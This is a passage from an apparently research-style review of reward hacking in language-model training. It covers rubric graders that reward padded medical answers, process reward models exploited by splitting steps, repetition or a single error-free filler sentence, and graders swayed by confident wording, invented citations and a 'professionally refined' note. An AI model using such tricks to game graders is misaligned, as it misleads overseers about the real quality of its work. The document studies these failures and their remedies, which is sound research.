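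Panels of expensive graders are often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a check that needs no grader. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, had it write responses, and compared the per-token probability of those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Across the four runs, this measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training grader's score was still at or near its highest at the end of every run, so it did not show when to stop training.

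### Longer answers and lower ratings

Responses grew much longer even with the strong grader. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the mean response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, or 2.8 times its original length. With the weak grader, it reached 4.1 times the original length. At about four characters per token, that would be slightly over the training limit of 2,000 tokens, so the weak-grader policy may well have been hitting the limit. In science, responses grew to 1.6 times their original length with the strong grader and 2.4 times with the weak one.

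The panel then rated the original model and the trained model from 1 to 7, this time without seeing the rubric. These are the averages for the medical run with the strong grader:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
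| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Overall quality also fell less with the stronger grader. By GPT-5.4's ratings, it fell by 2.26 points in medicine after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the best case, science with the strong grader, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons against the model it started from.

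The same three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

### Why the two verdicts differ

Mahmoud and colleagues propose an explanation based on what the rubrics contain. They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts into two classes. Presence-based criteria reward a response for containing something, such as a named symptom, a specific fact, a disclaimer or a particular style. Absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding errors or unwanted content, such as incorrect medical statements. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

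Rubrics tend to reward coverage more than they penalize faults because their writers can list the facts a good answer should include, but can't list every way an answer might be wrong, bloated or irrelevant. The bicarbonate rubric also favors coverage, with six criteria for things to include and a single pitfall worth one point.

If an extra paragraph in a rollout meets a criterion worth 5% of the rubric's weight, the reward rises by 0.05. A false statement in that paragraph lowers the reward only if one of the few absence-based criteria covers it and the grader notices it. Extra text can therefore raise the score much more easily than it can lower it. These runs used a β of only 0.01, so by the reweighting formula even small gains in score could shift the policy noticeably.

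The trained model's gains fit this account. It earned 42.5% of the presence-based weight, up from 27.6%, while its share of the absence-based weight fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Disclaimers, which a model can attach to almost any medical answer, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Specific factual claims, which require knowing the right fact, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

A panel member with the rubric checked the response against its items, and the trained model did meet more of them. Without the rubric, the same panel member judged the whole response, including the padding and the errors that the rubric left out. Applying the rubric more accurately can't close the gap between these judgments, because most of what got worse was not in the rubric.

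The instructions for the rubric-free comparison favored shorter answers, however. Graders had to rate conciseness as one of five qualities and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The score for factual correctness also depended on the number of errors, not their frequency. One or two errors earned a 5, and three or four earned a 3. A response with three times as many claims and the same share of false ones would therefore get a lower rating.

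Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints of the same policy on the same prompts, after subtracting each prompt's average. Responses that earned more presence-based credit tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), but their rate of errors per claim was almost uncorrelated with that credit (−0.01). Absence-based credit had no relationship with length. These correlations suggest that the policy made more claims at about the same accuracy, though a patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false statements.

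The trained model also wrote longer answers to HealthBench questions, but the increase was smaller, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Conciseness fell by 1.38 points there, factual correctness by 0.42 and overall quality by 0.24. The smaller growth in length is a more likely reason for these milder effects than HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which the paper connects with them. Those rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to absence-based criteria, which can account for differences in rubric scores. But the graders who gave the ratings above never saw the rubrics, and the policy never trained on them.

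### How far the result reaches

Mahmoud and colleagues describe their account of the mechanism as correlational. Responses grew longer as presence-based credit rose, but the researchers did not retrain with a different balance of criteria. They also ran each configuration with only one random seed, so their error bars cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. The exploitation rate's repeated climb in the larger models makes it less likely to be a fluke than the style ratings. The panel agreed with medical and scientific experts about individual criteria roughly as well as experts agree with each other, but no experts compared the two models' complete answers.

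*Eat Your Precision* (2026) later supplied part of the missing test. Ryu, Kim and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same rubrics, but with a different training grader. They describe the usual rubric reward as recall, the share of required content that a response covers. Their alternative also measures precision, the share of a response's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct, and combines the two in a weighted harmonic mean.

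For example, suppose a response covers 80% of the rubric in 20 sentences, of which 8 are necessary and correct. Recall is 0.8 and precision is 0.4, so with equal weights the reward is 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.53. If a second response keeps those 8 sentences and drops 10 of the others, its precision and reward are both 0.8. Under the ordinary coverage reward, both responses would earn 0.8.

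A policy trained on coverage alone won 10.6% of comparisons with the original model on medical questions, as judged by GPT-5.4, a held-out grader given no rubric. When training also included precision, the policy won 68.0%, and its responses were 2.6 times shorter with similar coverage. On HealthBench, the win rate was 22.1% with coverage alone and 74.1% with precision included. Both runs used GRPO, so the algorithm's own effect on length can't explain the difference.

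This is good evidence that the coverage reward causes the padding. It is weaker evidence that the shorter answers are as much better as the win rate suggests, because the main comparison favoured concise and accurate answers, as the new reward does. The comparison reused the rubric-free instructions from the Scale AI study. Ryu and colleagues report that the model also stayed ahead of the original under other instructions.

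Neither experiment involved a long hidden reasoning trace. The policy wrote one response of up to 2,000 tokens, and the grader read all of it, so any effect of a coverage reward on hidden traces has to be inferred.

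## Step-by-step grading and padded reasoning

The rubric graders in those experiments read a finished response. Step-by-step graders score the reasoning itself, so experiments with them show more directly how a grader changes the way a model reasons. Most of these experiments train models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and the models write all their reasoning where the grader can read it. The model's formatting marks where each step begins and ends, so a model can receive more or fewer scores for the same mathematics by dividing it differently.

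### Sum, average and minimum

A trainer usually combines the step scores into one reward by taking their sum, average or minimum. Suppose a solution has three good steps and one bad one, and the grader gives 0.9 to each good step and 0.2 to the bad one. The policy then splits each good step into three, and the grader again gives a score of 0.9 to each of the nine.

| Rule | Three good steps, one bad | Nine good steps, one bad | Gain from splitting |
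|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.9 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| Average | 0.725 | 0.83 | 0.105 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Splitting the steps leaves the argument and its error unchanged. The sum nearly triples because every step with a positive score adds to it, so it can grow without limit. The average can't exceed the best step score, but extra good steps raise it by diluting the bad one. If all the steps score the same, splitting them doesn't change the average, so averaging encourages splitting only in solutions where the grader has found a fault.

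When a solution's reward is its lowest step score, a policy can raise the reward only by improving the worst step. But this rule penalises longer solutions when the grader makes mistakes. If the grader wrongly fails one good step in twenty, at random, a correct four-step solution has every step passed 81% of the time, and a correct ten-step solution only 60% of the time. The rule therefore favours short solutions, and most of all text that contains nothing to fault.

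### What the trained models wrote

Padding appeared early when step scores were summed. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, adding a process reward model's step scores to a reward for correct answers. One problem was to find the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The trained model began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98 and 0.96, then wrote steps of a single word or an emoji. The rewards totaled 146, although a correct answer was worth only 5. No step can score above 1, so the response must have had more than 140 steps.

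Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training on the answer check alone. With the step scores added, it was 11.2% after the first pass through the data and fell further with more training. The step labels used for the process reward model probably contributed. The researchers counted a step as correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer, and an empty step doesn't stop a continuation from succeeding.

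Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that the sum can also teach a model to plan without solving. Their process reward model learned from human judgments of individual steps, and they used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They publish the scores for one rollout of nine steps, in which the first three steps are "thinking" and the other six work out the solution:

| Step | Kind | Score | Sum of this and later scores |
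|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 |
| 2 | thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 3 | thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 4 | solving | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| 5 | solving | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| 6 | solving | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| 7 | solving | −0.70 | −1.24 |
| 8 | solving | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| 9 | solving | −0.32 | −0.32 |

The last column determines the update, before the trainer subtracts any baseline. The update makes the three thinking steps more likely and all six solving steps less likely, including steps 4 and 6, which had good scores. Planning is unlikely to score badly because it contains little that can be wrong. Training with the sum collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the model's average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

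The same team also saw models put a whole solution into one enormous step. This happened when the trainer subtracted the average step score of the other responses once for every step, so a response with more steps lost more even when its total was equal. The minimum rule was not the cause, and applying the baseline per token avoided the problem. A third failure occurred under the minimum rule, around training step 270, when the model replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. This type of process reward model reads from left to right and scores each step based only on the text so far, so it can give a polite phrase a high score as the opening of a solution even if no solution follows.

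The average led to splitting. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO and a grader that writes out a check of every step, marks it correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards was

0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

where k is the number of correct steps out of n, and y is 1 for a positive verdict and 0 for a negative one. The policy solved one problem in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270, with simple additions spread over several steps. If the grader had marked one step wrong in each version, the longer one would have earned only about 0.011 more. In a group where all the verdicts agree, GRPO's division can turn a gap of that size into a full-sized advantage. This reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four that the researchers tried.

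Another of their rewards produced the opposite style. It gave each correct step a score of 1/K, where K is the number of steps in the solution, and normalized these scores across all the steps in the group. If a group has two correct solutions, one with ten steps worth 0.1 each and one with a single step worth 1, the average over the eleven steps is 0.18. Each of the ten steps falls below that average, and the single step is far above it. After normalization, the ten-step solution's scores add up to a negative total, and the one-step solution gets an equally large positive one. Without a penalty to prevent it, the policy learned to put the whole solution in one step.

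Repetition is the last of these styles. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two existing kinds of process reward model. One judges each step separately, and the other, called PQM, learns to rank neighbouring steps. In both runs the reward climbed quickly while accuracy declined on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Responses became very long, and a 0-to-1 measure of repeated phrases came close to 1.

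Checking final answers doesn't always prevent repetition. Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run that also checked answers on a tenth of the problems. At step 361, long and highly repetitive responses began to pass the answer check, and by step 365 training had collapsed. The researchers tried giving these responses a reward of zero, but this helped little because the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

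### Whether the scores follow the logic

Padding could arise because a grader likes the look of mathematical text, or because the trainer adds up reasonable scores in a bad way. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two public process reward models, one from Qwen and one from Skywork, on altered solutions. Some alterations changed only the wording, as in a paired test. Others damaged the solution or separated it from its question, and should have lowered the score a lot. These are the average changes in score for the 7-billion-parameter versions:

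| Alteration | Qwen grader | Skywork grader |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Neither grader gave higher scores to wordier steps, so on this test they didn't show the length bias that Soumik found in some general-purpose graders. Both were inconsistent at detecting bad logic, and Skywork in particular took off only 0.15 for an unfounded assumption. The graders' relative strengths are less clear, because the paper's main text describes Skywork as the one that reliably penalizes an unrelated question, but these averages show a larger drop for Qwen.

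Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models work as "fluency detectors" rather than checkers of reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for the Qwen grader, whose scores changed sharply in response to altered numbers and added assumptions. Their training experiments support it better. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, using only the grader's score as the reward. When that reward was a smaller Skywork grader's score for the last step, it rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never got above 3–4%.

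To find out why the scores had risen, the researchers had the trained model's solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. With the larger Skywork grader, rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered scores by only 0.02 on average. A grader's scores can therefore seem almost unaffected by style on ordinary text and still reward wording that appears only after a policy has trained against it. Given the accuracy, the other 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning either.

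The Qwen grader identifies the first error in a solution, so the researchers used the lowest score it gave to any step as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy gave the same output for every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Because that sentence contains no error, it received the highest possible reward.

AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size. Almost every rollout fails, so the grader has little correct reasoning to reinforce, and small differences in style matter most when all the rollouts in a group have failed. The experiment shows that a policy can exploit these graders, but a run on easier problems could have ended differently.

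### Three causes of longer reasoning

A model's reasoning may grow longer during training because the grader, or the rule for combining its scores, rewards extra steps. The optimizer may also lengthen it, since the common form of GRPO, which divides by length, penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones. The extra reasoning may also be useful, in which case it isn't trace inflation. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that reasoning grew longer under rule-based rewards. That growth could reflect real benefit, the optimizer or both.

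Several of the experiments hold the optimizer fixed and change the reward. Gao and colleagues used PPO throughout, which doesn't divide by length as GRPO does. When they added summed step scores to the reward, length and step count rose sharply. Accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, so the extra text wasn't helping. When they added a score for the whole solution instead, length and step count stayed close to those with the answer check alone. *Linking Process to Outcome* reports that the same training method produced long, repetitive text with two process reward models but not with the paper's own.

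The ScalePRM runs are more directly relevant to GRPO because their objective, like GRPO's, divides by length. The number of steps rose under one reward and fell to a single step under another. Both runs used the same optimizer, so the reward must have determined the direction of the change. How much the optimizer contributed to the growth is still unknown.

A fuller test would train the same starting model with a step grader and with an answer check, each with and without GRPO's division by length, and repeat all four runs with several random seeds. Comparing the two rewards would measure how much the grader contributes to the added reasoning, and comparing the two versions of GRPO would measure the optimizer's contribution. To test whether the added reasoning is useful, researchers could cut the trained model's reasoning back to its earlier length, have it answer from there, and see whether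 accuracy drops.

None of these studies ran that combination, but Rahman and colleagues ran a useful part of it, a control in which a coin flip decided every reward. Any growth in length under random rewards could come only from the optimizer. They used the control to check accuracy, which stayed flat at 29.67%, and their comparison plot shows reward and accuracy but not length.

### Rewards that extra steps can't raise

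Gao and colleagues proposed two changes to the step rewards. The first, clipping, sets a threshold η and replaces each score r with min(r − η, 0). With η at 0.8, every good step in the opening example earns 0 and the bad step earns −0.6, so the total is −0.6 both before and after splitting. The second takes differences. Each step earns its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last earns nothing. When these are added up, all the intermediate scores cancel:

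(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + r₍K−1₎ = r₁

A solution's total is then the score of its first step plus the reward for a correct answer, however many steps it has.

Both changes stopped the collapse, but the step scores then added at most 0.8 points. Accuracy on MATH was 30.3% with clipping, 30.7% with differences and 31.4% with the two combined, against 30.6% for the answer check alone. The more familiar remedies, a fixed penalty per step and dividing the reward by length, did worse in tests on artificial solutions. With either one, a solution padded with repetition could still rank above the correct one.

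Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score, and later steps receive zero, because they can't change the outcome. In practice they use a smooth version that multiplies each score by a weight:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. At their setting of 0.1, the solution in the opening example earns 0.202 before splitting and 0.206 after, so very little of the incentive to split steps is left. In the nine-step rollout, the smooth version lowers the probability of every step, most of all step 5, which is the first with a negative score.

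With this rule, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned about as well from step scores alone as from answer checks, averaging 48.3% over five benchmarks in both cases. (The paper reports 49.3% for step scores, but the five scores behind that figure average 48.3%.) Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%, mostly because accuracy on AMC23, a small competition test, rose from 60% to 82.5%. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't reflect the later collapse into empty replies that Cheng and colleagues saw in every run that relied on step scores alone. The runs with some answer checks and normal weights stayed stable.

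Zhang and colleagues changed the grader to estimate h(t), the probability that step t is wrong given that every earlier step was right. The chance that the whole solution succeeds is the product of the terms 1 − h(t), and the reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)). These rewards sum to the logarithm of the chance of success. None of them is positive, so a filler step can't raise the total. Suppose the scores in the opening example are values of 1 − h(t). The chance of success is then 0.9³ × 0.2, or 0.146. If each 0.9 step is split into three parts without changing the risk of an error, each part should score about 0.965, because 0.965³ is about 0.9, and the total reward stays the same. If the grader mistakenly gives each part 0.9, the estimated chance of success falls to 0.077, so padding lowers the reward.

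Without any answer checks during policy training, this method reached 77.8% on MATH-500. The ordinary process reward model reached 71.6%, about the same as Cheng and colleagues measured for the untrained model, and training on answer checks alone reached 76.2%. The gap looks far larger on the 2024 AIME, 43.3% against 10.0%, but that test has only 30 problems. Adding answer checks to the new method lowered its AIME score to 33.3%, which suggests that these scores vary a lot by chance. The method still depends on answer keys, because the grader's training labels include whether each solution's final answer was right.

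Another option is to have the grader check every step but leave the step scores out of the reward. When Rahman and colleagues used only the final verdict as the reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.4% over six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% with answer checks. The step-by-step check still helped, because a grader that gave a verdict without it produced a weaker policy. In early runs, the policy learned to follow a failed attempt with an unrelated problem that it could solve. The grader gave the whole response full marks, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The researchers then gave no reward to responses with more than one answer or with any text after the answer.

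## Preference for confident and authoritative wording

In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, wording alone earned part of the trained policy's gain in score. One property of wording that a grader may respond to is expressed confidence, meaning how sure a text sounds. Writers lower it with hedges such as "perhaps", raise it with boosters such as "clearly", or state it as a number. Here is one derivation in two versions, for the question of how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 6:

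| Hedged | Assertive |
|---|---|
| The smallest one is probably 102, and the largest should be 996. That seems to give (996 − 102) / 6 + 1 = 150, though I may be off by one at the ends. | The smallest one is clearly 102, and the largest is 996. That gives exactly (996 − 102) / 6 + 1 = 150, with no doubt about the ends. |

Both versions take the same steps to the same correct answer.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy, and measuring it takes many answers. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 60 answers and gets 48 right, then states 60% confidence in another 40 and gets 24 right. It is overconfident by 10 points in the first group and exactly calibrated in the second. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual summary, weights each gap by its group's share of the answers, giving 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points. If training makes every answer sound more confident,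 calibration improves in an underconfident model and gets worse in an overconfident one.

### Penalties for hedging

EMBER, a benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), tests how graders react to such wording. The researchers took the 20 hedges and 20 boosters that language models use most often, had GPT-4o work them into existing answers, and had people check the results. In one part, the grader saw a question and a reference answer, and marked a response right or wrong. In the other, it chose the correct output from two. The table shows how often each grader accepted right answers written by GPT-4, and how often it chose the correct output.

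| Grader | Accepts right answer, plain | With booster | With hedge | Picks correct output, both plain | Correct output hedged, wrong one plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

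When right answers were hedged, GPT-4o rejected about a fifth of those it had accepted in plain wording, although the reference answer was in its prompt. It also rejected more wrong answers when they were hedged (88.6%, against 82.1% in plain wording), so hedging counted against a response whether or not it was correct. Most graders treated plain statements best, those with boosters such as "definitely" slightly worse, and hedged ones worst, which would encourage a policy to state answers plainly more than to add boosters. The wording hardly affected nine human annotators, whose accuracy was 87.3% on plain and boosted answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

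The largest effect came from a comparison of two models. With Llama 3 70B as the grader, GPT-4o's outputs beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's outputs only, its win rate fell to 22.8%. This 35.8-point drop is about twice the 16.5 points that the same grader lost in the table, probably because both outputs in this comparison could be right, or neither, so wording could decide the winner more often.

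More recent graders seem harder to mislead with confident wording. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, rewrote 500 pairs of answers to factual questions so that the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one doubtful. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer in 99.0% of pairs, Gemma 4 26B in 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b in 92.4%. There are no figures for the original pairs, so some of these errors may be unrelated to tone. But adding a warning about confident phrasing to the prompt roughly halved the errors of Gemma and gpt-oss, which suggests that tone caused many of them.

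Each of those pairs had a true answer and a false one, so the grader could judge by more than tone. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) removed that difference. Its graders compared summaries of a document, and confident phrasing shifted both their verdicts and their written explanations even when the underlying summaries were identical. Scoring along fixed criteria such as accuracy and fluency did not prevent this. The researchers suspect that a grader can fit its score on each criterion to a preference it has already formed.

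### Expert labels and citations

AI graders can also favor a text because of its stated source. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt included each text's supposed origin, and the researchers then swapped these labels. On the everyday questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 62% of the time when it was attributed to a human expert and the other to an unknown source. With the labels swapped, it picked the same answers 44% of the time, an 18-point swing. Labelling one answer as written in 2025 and the other in 1950 produced a 30-point swing. On the stories, Gemini picked the first one 83% of the time when it was attributed to a human and the other to a language model, and 61% of the time after the swap.

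The graders never mentioned a label in their justifications. They explained every choice by qualities such as clarity or completeness, so a developer who read the justifications for signs of bias would have found none. Some of the smaller swings, of 3 or 4 points, amount to only three or four pairs and might not appear in a second sample. The expert label was tested only with GPT-4o on the everyday questions.

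Access to evidence doesn't always remove the effect. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a grader that could use tools to inspect a database migration. The grader confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but it deferred to a false "expert" pre-screening note and failed the run. The score was 0.70 with the note and 0.99 without it.

During training, a policy can't attach a label to its own response, because the trainer writes the grader's prompt, but it can write a citation. When Yin and colleagues added invented studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers and left the right answers plain, accuracy fell to 78.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b and 51.0% for Gemma 4. Gemma's score is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. It scored 42 points higher on the confidence test, which drew on the same question set, so question difficulty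 can't explain much of the gap. When the researchers asked Claude to review its mistakes, it typically recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still called its verdict unbiased.

Xu and colleagues found almost no benefit from citations. They had Llama 3.1 8B score single answers from 1 to 10, and inserting one plausible reference into each answer raised the average only from 5.84 to 5.86. The other test rewrote whole answers in the style of a research summary, which adds much more than a bracketed reference and may explain the different results. But adding "[citation needed]" to the claims, with a note that no source supported them, lowered the average to 5.05. The drop was largest on medical research questions, at 1.25 points.

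All seven graders that Xu and colleagues tested showed the same asymmetry. Unfavourable cues lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points on average, while favourable ones raised them by 0.02 to 0.24. The exception among the favourable cues was a closing note, which any model could learn to add, that the response "has been carefully revised and professionally refined". It raised Llama's average score to 6.61.

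### Inside the grader

Xu and colleagues recorded a grader's hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a text, to see what happens inside the grader when a cue changes its score. The hidden states for ordinary answers clustered together. Those for answers with an added cue lay away from the cluster, in a direction that depended on the type of cue and became more distinct in deeper layers.

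The researchers then changed the hidden states directly. With h as the hidden state at one layer and v as the direction for a type of cue, they computed

h′ = h + α · v

and let the remaining layers run as usual. With a positive α, the grader scored a clean answer as if it carried the cue. With a negative α, its score for an answer that did carry the cue returned to nearly normal. A random direction of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. Using the direction for a different cue worked less than half as well as using the right one, but still several times better than a random direction, so the cues seem to share part of their mechanism.

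The directions also helped predict which scores would drop. On three benchmarks not used to find them, a simple classifier based on the directions reached an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A language model that only read the text reached 0.63. Xu and colleagues claim only that changing the hidden state along these directions is enough to produce biased scores, because a grader might also produce them in other ways. They ran the steering tests on three unfavourable cues, and hedging was not among the seven types they studied.

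Whether an AI grader's reaction to such cues is a bias depends partly on how people react to them. Graduate students who rated 250 pairs for each of four cue types, including citations and the revision note, found the pairs about equal in quality, with averages between 2.96 and 3.04 on a scale where 3 means equal. But Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Guiming Chen and colleagues in which fake references swayed human judges as well as AI ones.

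### From penalized hedges to overconfident reasoning

The argument that AI graders make policies overconfident has several premises, some better supported than others. The first is that graders penalize hedges. EMBER supports this, with large differences between graders, but its examples are mostly a sentence long. A grader reading a full derivation has much more to judge and might give a single "probably" less weight.

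For GRPO to reduce hedging, rollouts for the same prompt must also differ in how much they hedge, which depends on the starting model. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier findings that language models favour decisiveness and hedge little. In a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues, models stated an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of quality. If only one rollout in twenty contains a hedge, training can lower the share of hedged answers by at most five percentage points, however heavily GRPO penalizes each one.

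The penalty for hedging must then be consistent across prompts, but GPT-4-turbo's was not. It accepted slightly more of GPT-4's correct answers when they were hedged, but when comparing outputs it favoured the unhedged one. A policy trained with this grader on both kinds of task would receive inconsistent rewards for hedging.

Finally, even a small penalty on hedging can decide how answers rank when no stronger signal separates them. Correctness often does not. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong in 57% of training groups.

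If all four premises hold, training should make hedges rarer. The premises alone don't show that it would also make visible self-correction rarer, because a correction changes the reasoning as well as the tone. If the derivation above had read "(996 − 102) / 6 = 149; no, that leaves out one end, so 150", a step-by-step grader could mark the 149 as an error. If the reward is the lowest step score, this solution would then earn less than one without the mistake, even if the grader had no preference about tone. The policy could raise its reward by making fewer mistakes, which would be an improvement, or by no longer writing them down, which would not. When the grader sees only the final response, this pressure affects the trace indirectly, if at all, and a reward for correct answers favours any self-correction that helps to find them.

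### Confidence before and after training

The closest experimental evidence comes from learned reward models. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested them on responses that were identical except for a line stating a confidence from 0 to 10. The reward models consistently scored responses higher when the stated confidence was higher, even responses that the benchmark listed as the worse of a pair. The paper also compared two published models before and after preference training. On a multiple-choice test, the models stated a range of confidence levels before the training and mostly stated levels near the top of the scale after it.

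They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B using PPO. Ordinary training generally raised accuracy on six datasets but made calibration worse than in the starting model. The reward model's preference for high confidence scores can't be the direct cause, because the prompts in those runs never asked for a score. Two further sets of runs, in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a score, better isolate the effect of the reward model. One set used the original reward model, and the other used a version fine-tuned to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The fine-tuned version gave better calibration. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it left Llama with an expected calibration error (ECE) 6.44 points lower than after ordinary PPO and accuracy 2.73 points higher.

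How a reward treats confidence does affect the policy, at least when the prompt asks for confidence as a number. This may not hold for hedges inside a chain of reasoning or for prompted AI graders. In the GRPO runs by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty on a reward model's score slightly raised the policy's stated confidence.

Models can also become overconfident without a grader that prefers confident wording. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained three small models with rewards that differed in how they treated stated confidence. The reward for correctness alone produced the most overconfident models on nearly every dataset. This makes sense because such a reward penalizes a wrong answer equally whether the model claims 50% or 100% confidence. A rise in confidence after training with an AI grader is therefore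 weak evidence of a grader preference unless a second run, with an answer key in place of the grader, shows a smaller rise.

Researchers don't yet seem to have counted hedges or self-corrections in a policy's reasoning before and after training with a prompted AI grader, so there is no direct evidence on whether this training changes how often they appear. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tracked how well the grader's probabilities matched the accuracy of the policy's answers as the policy changed, but did not compare the policy's own hedging. One grader had an expected calibration error of 0.074 and another 0.141. Responses grew longer, but the first grader's reward did not rise.

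### When a penalty on hedging is fair

A grader might be right to mark hedges down, because people hedge for reasons other than doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) lists politeness and protecting one's credibility among these reasons. A model that learned the habit from human text may write "I think" before claims it never gets wrong. The hedges in EMBER gave no information about correctness, because the researchers added them to both right and wrong answers.

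Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured how well hedges indicate a model's own certainty. They estimated its certainty in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted the sentence. They then averaged the certainty of the sentences containing each hedge. Across 13 models and 11 datasets, these averages differed little between hedges, and the same hedge could appear with quite different levels of certainty on different tasks.

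Models ranked their hedges fairly consistently from task to task, but much of this consistency came from the difference between using a hedge and using none. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can thus learn something from whether a model hedges, but rather little from whether it chose "perhaps" or "probably". Training that removes all hedges would remove the more useful signal.

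Suppose a model hedges 30% of its claims, and 60% of the hedged claims and 90% of the others are true. The hedges are informative because hedged claims are less likely to be true. If training removed the hedges without changing the claims, every claim would sound confident, but only 81% would be true. For a reader who had learned to trust unhedged claims, the share of those claims that are false would rise from 10% to 19%. If 90% of the hedged claims had also been true, removing the hedges would not harm the reader.

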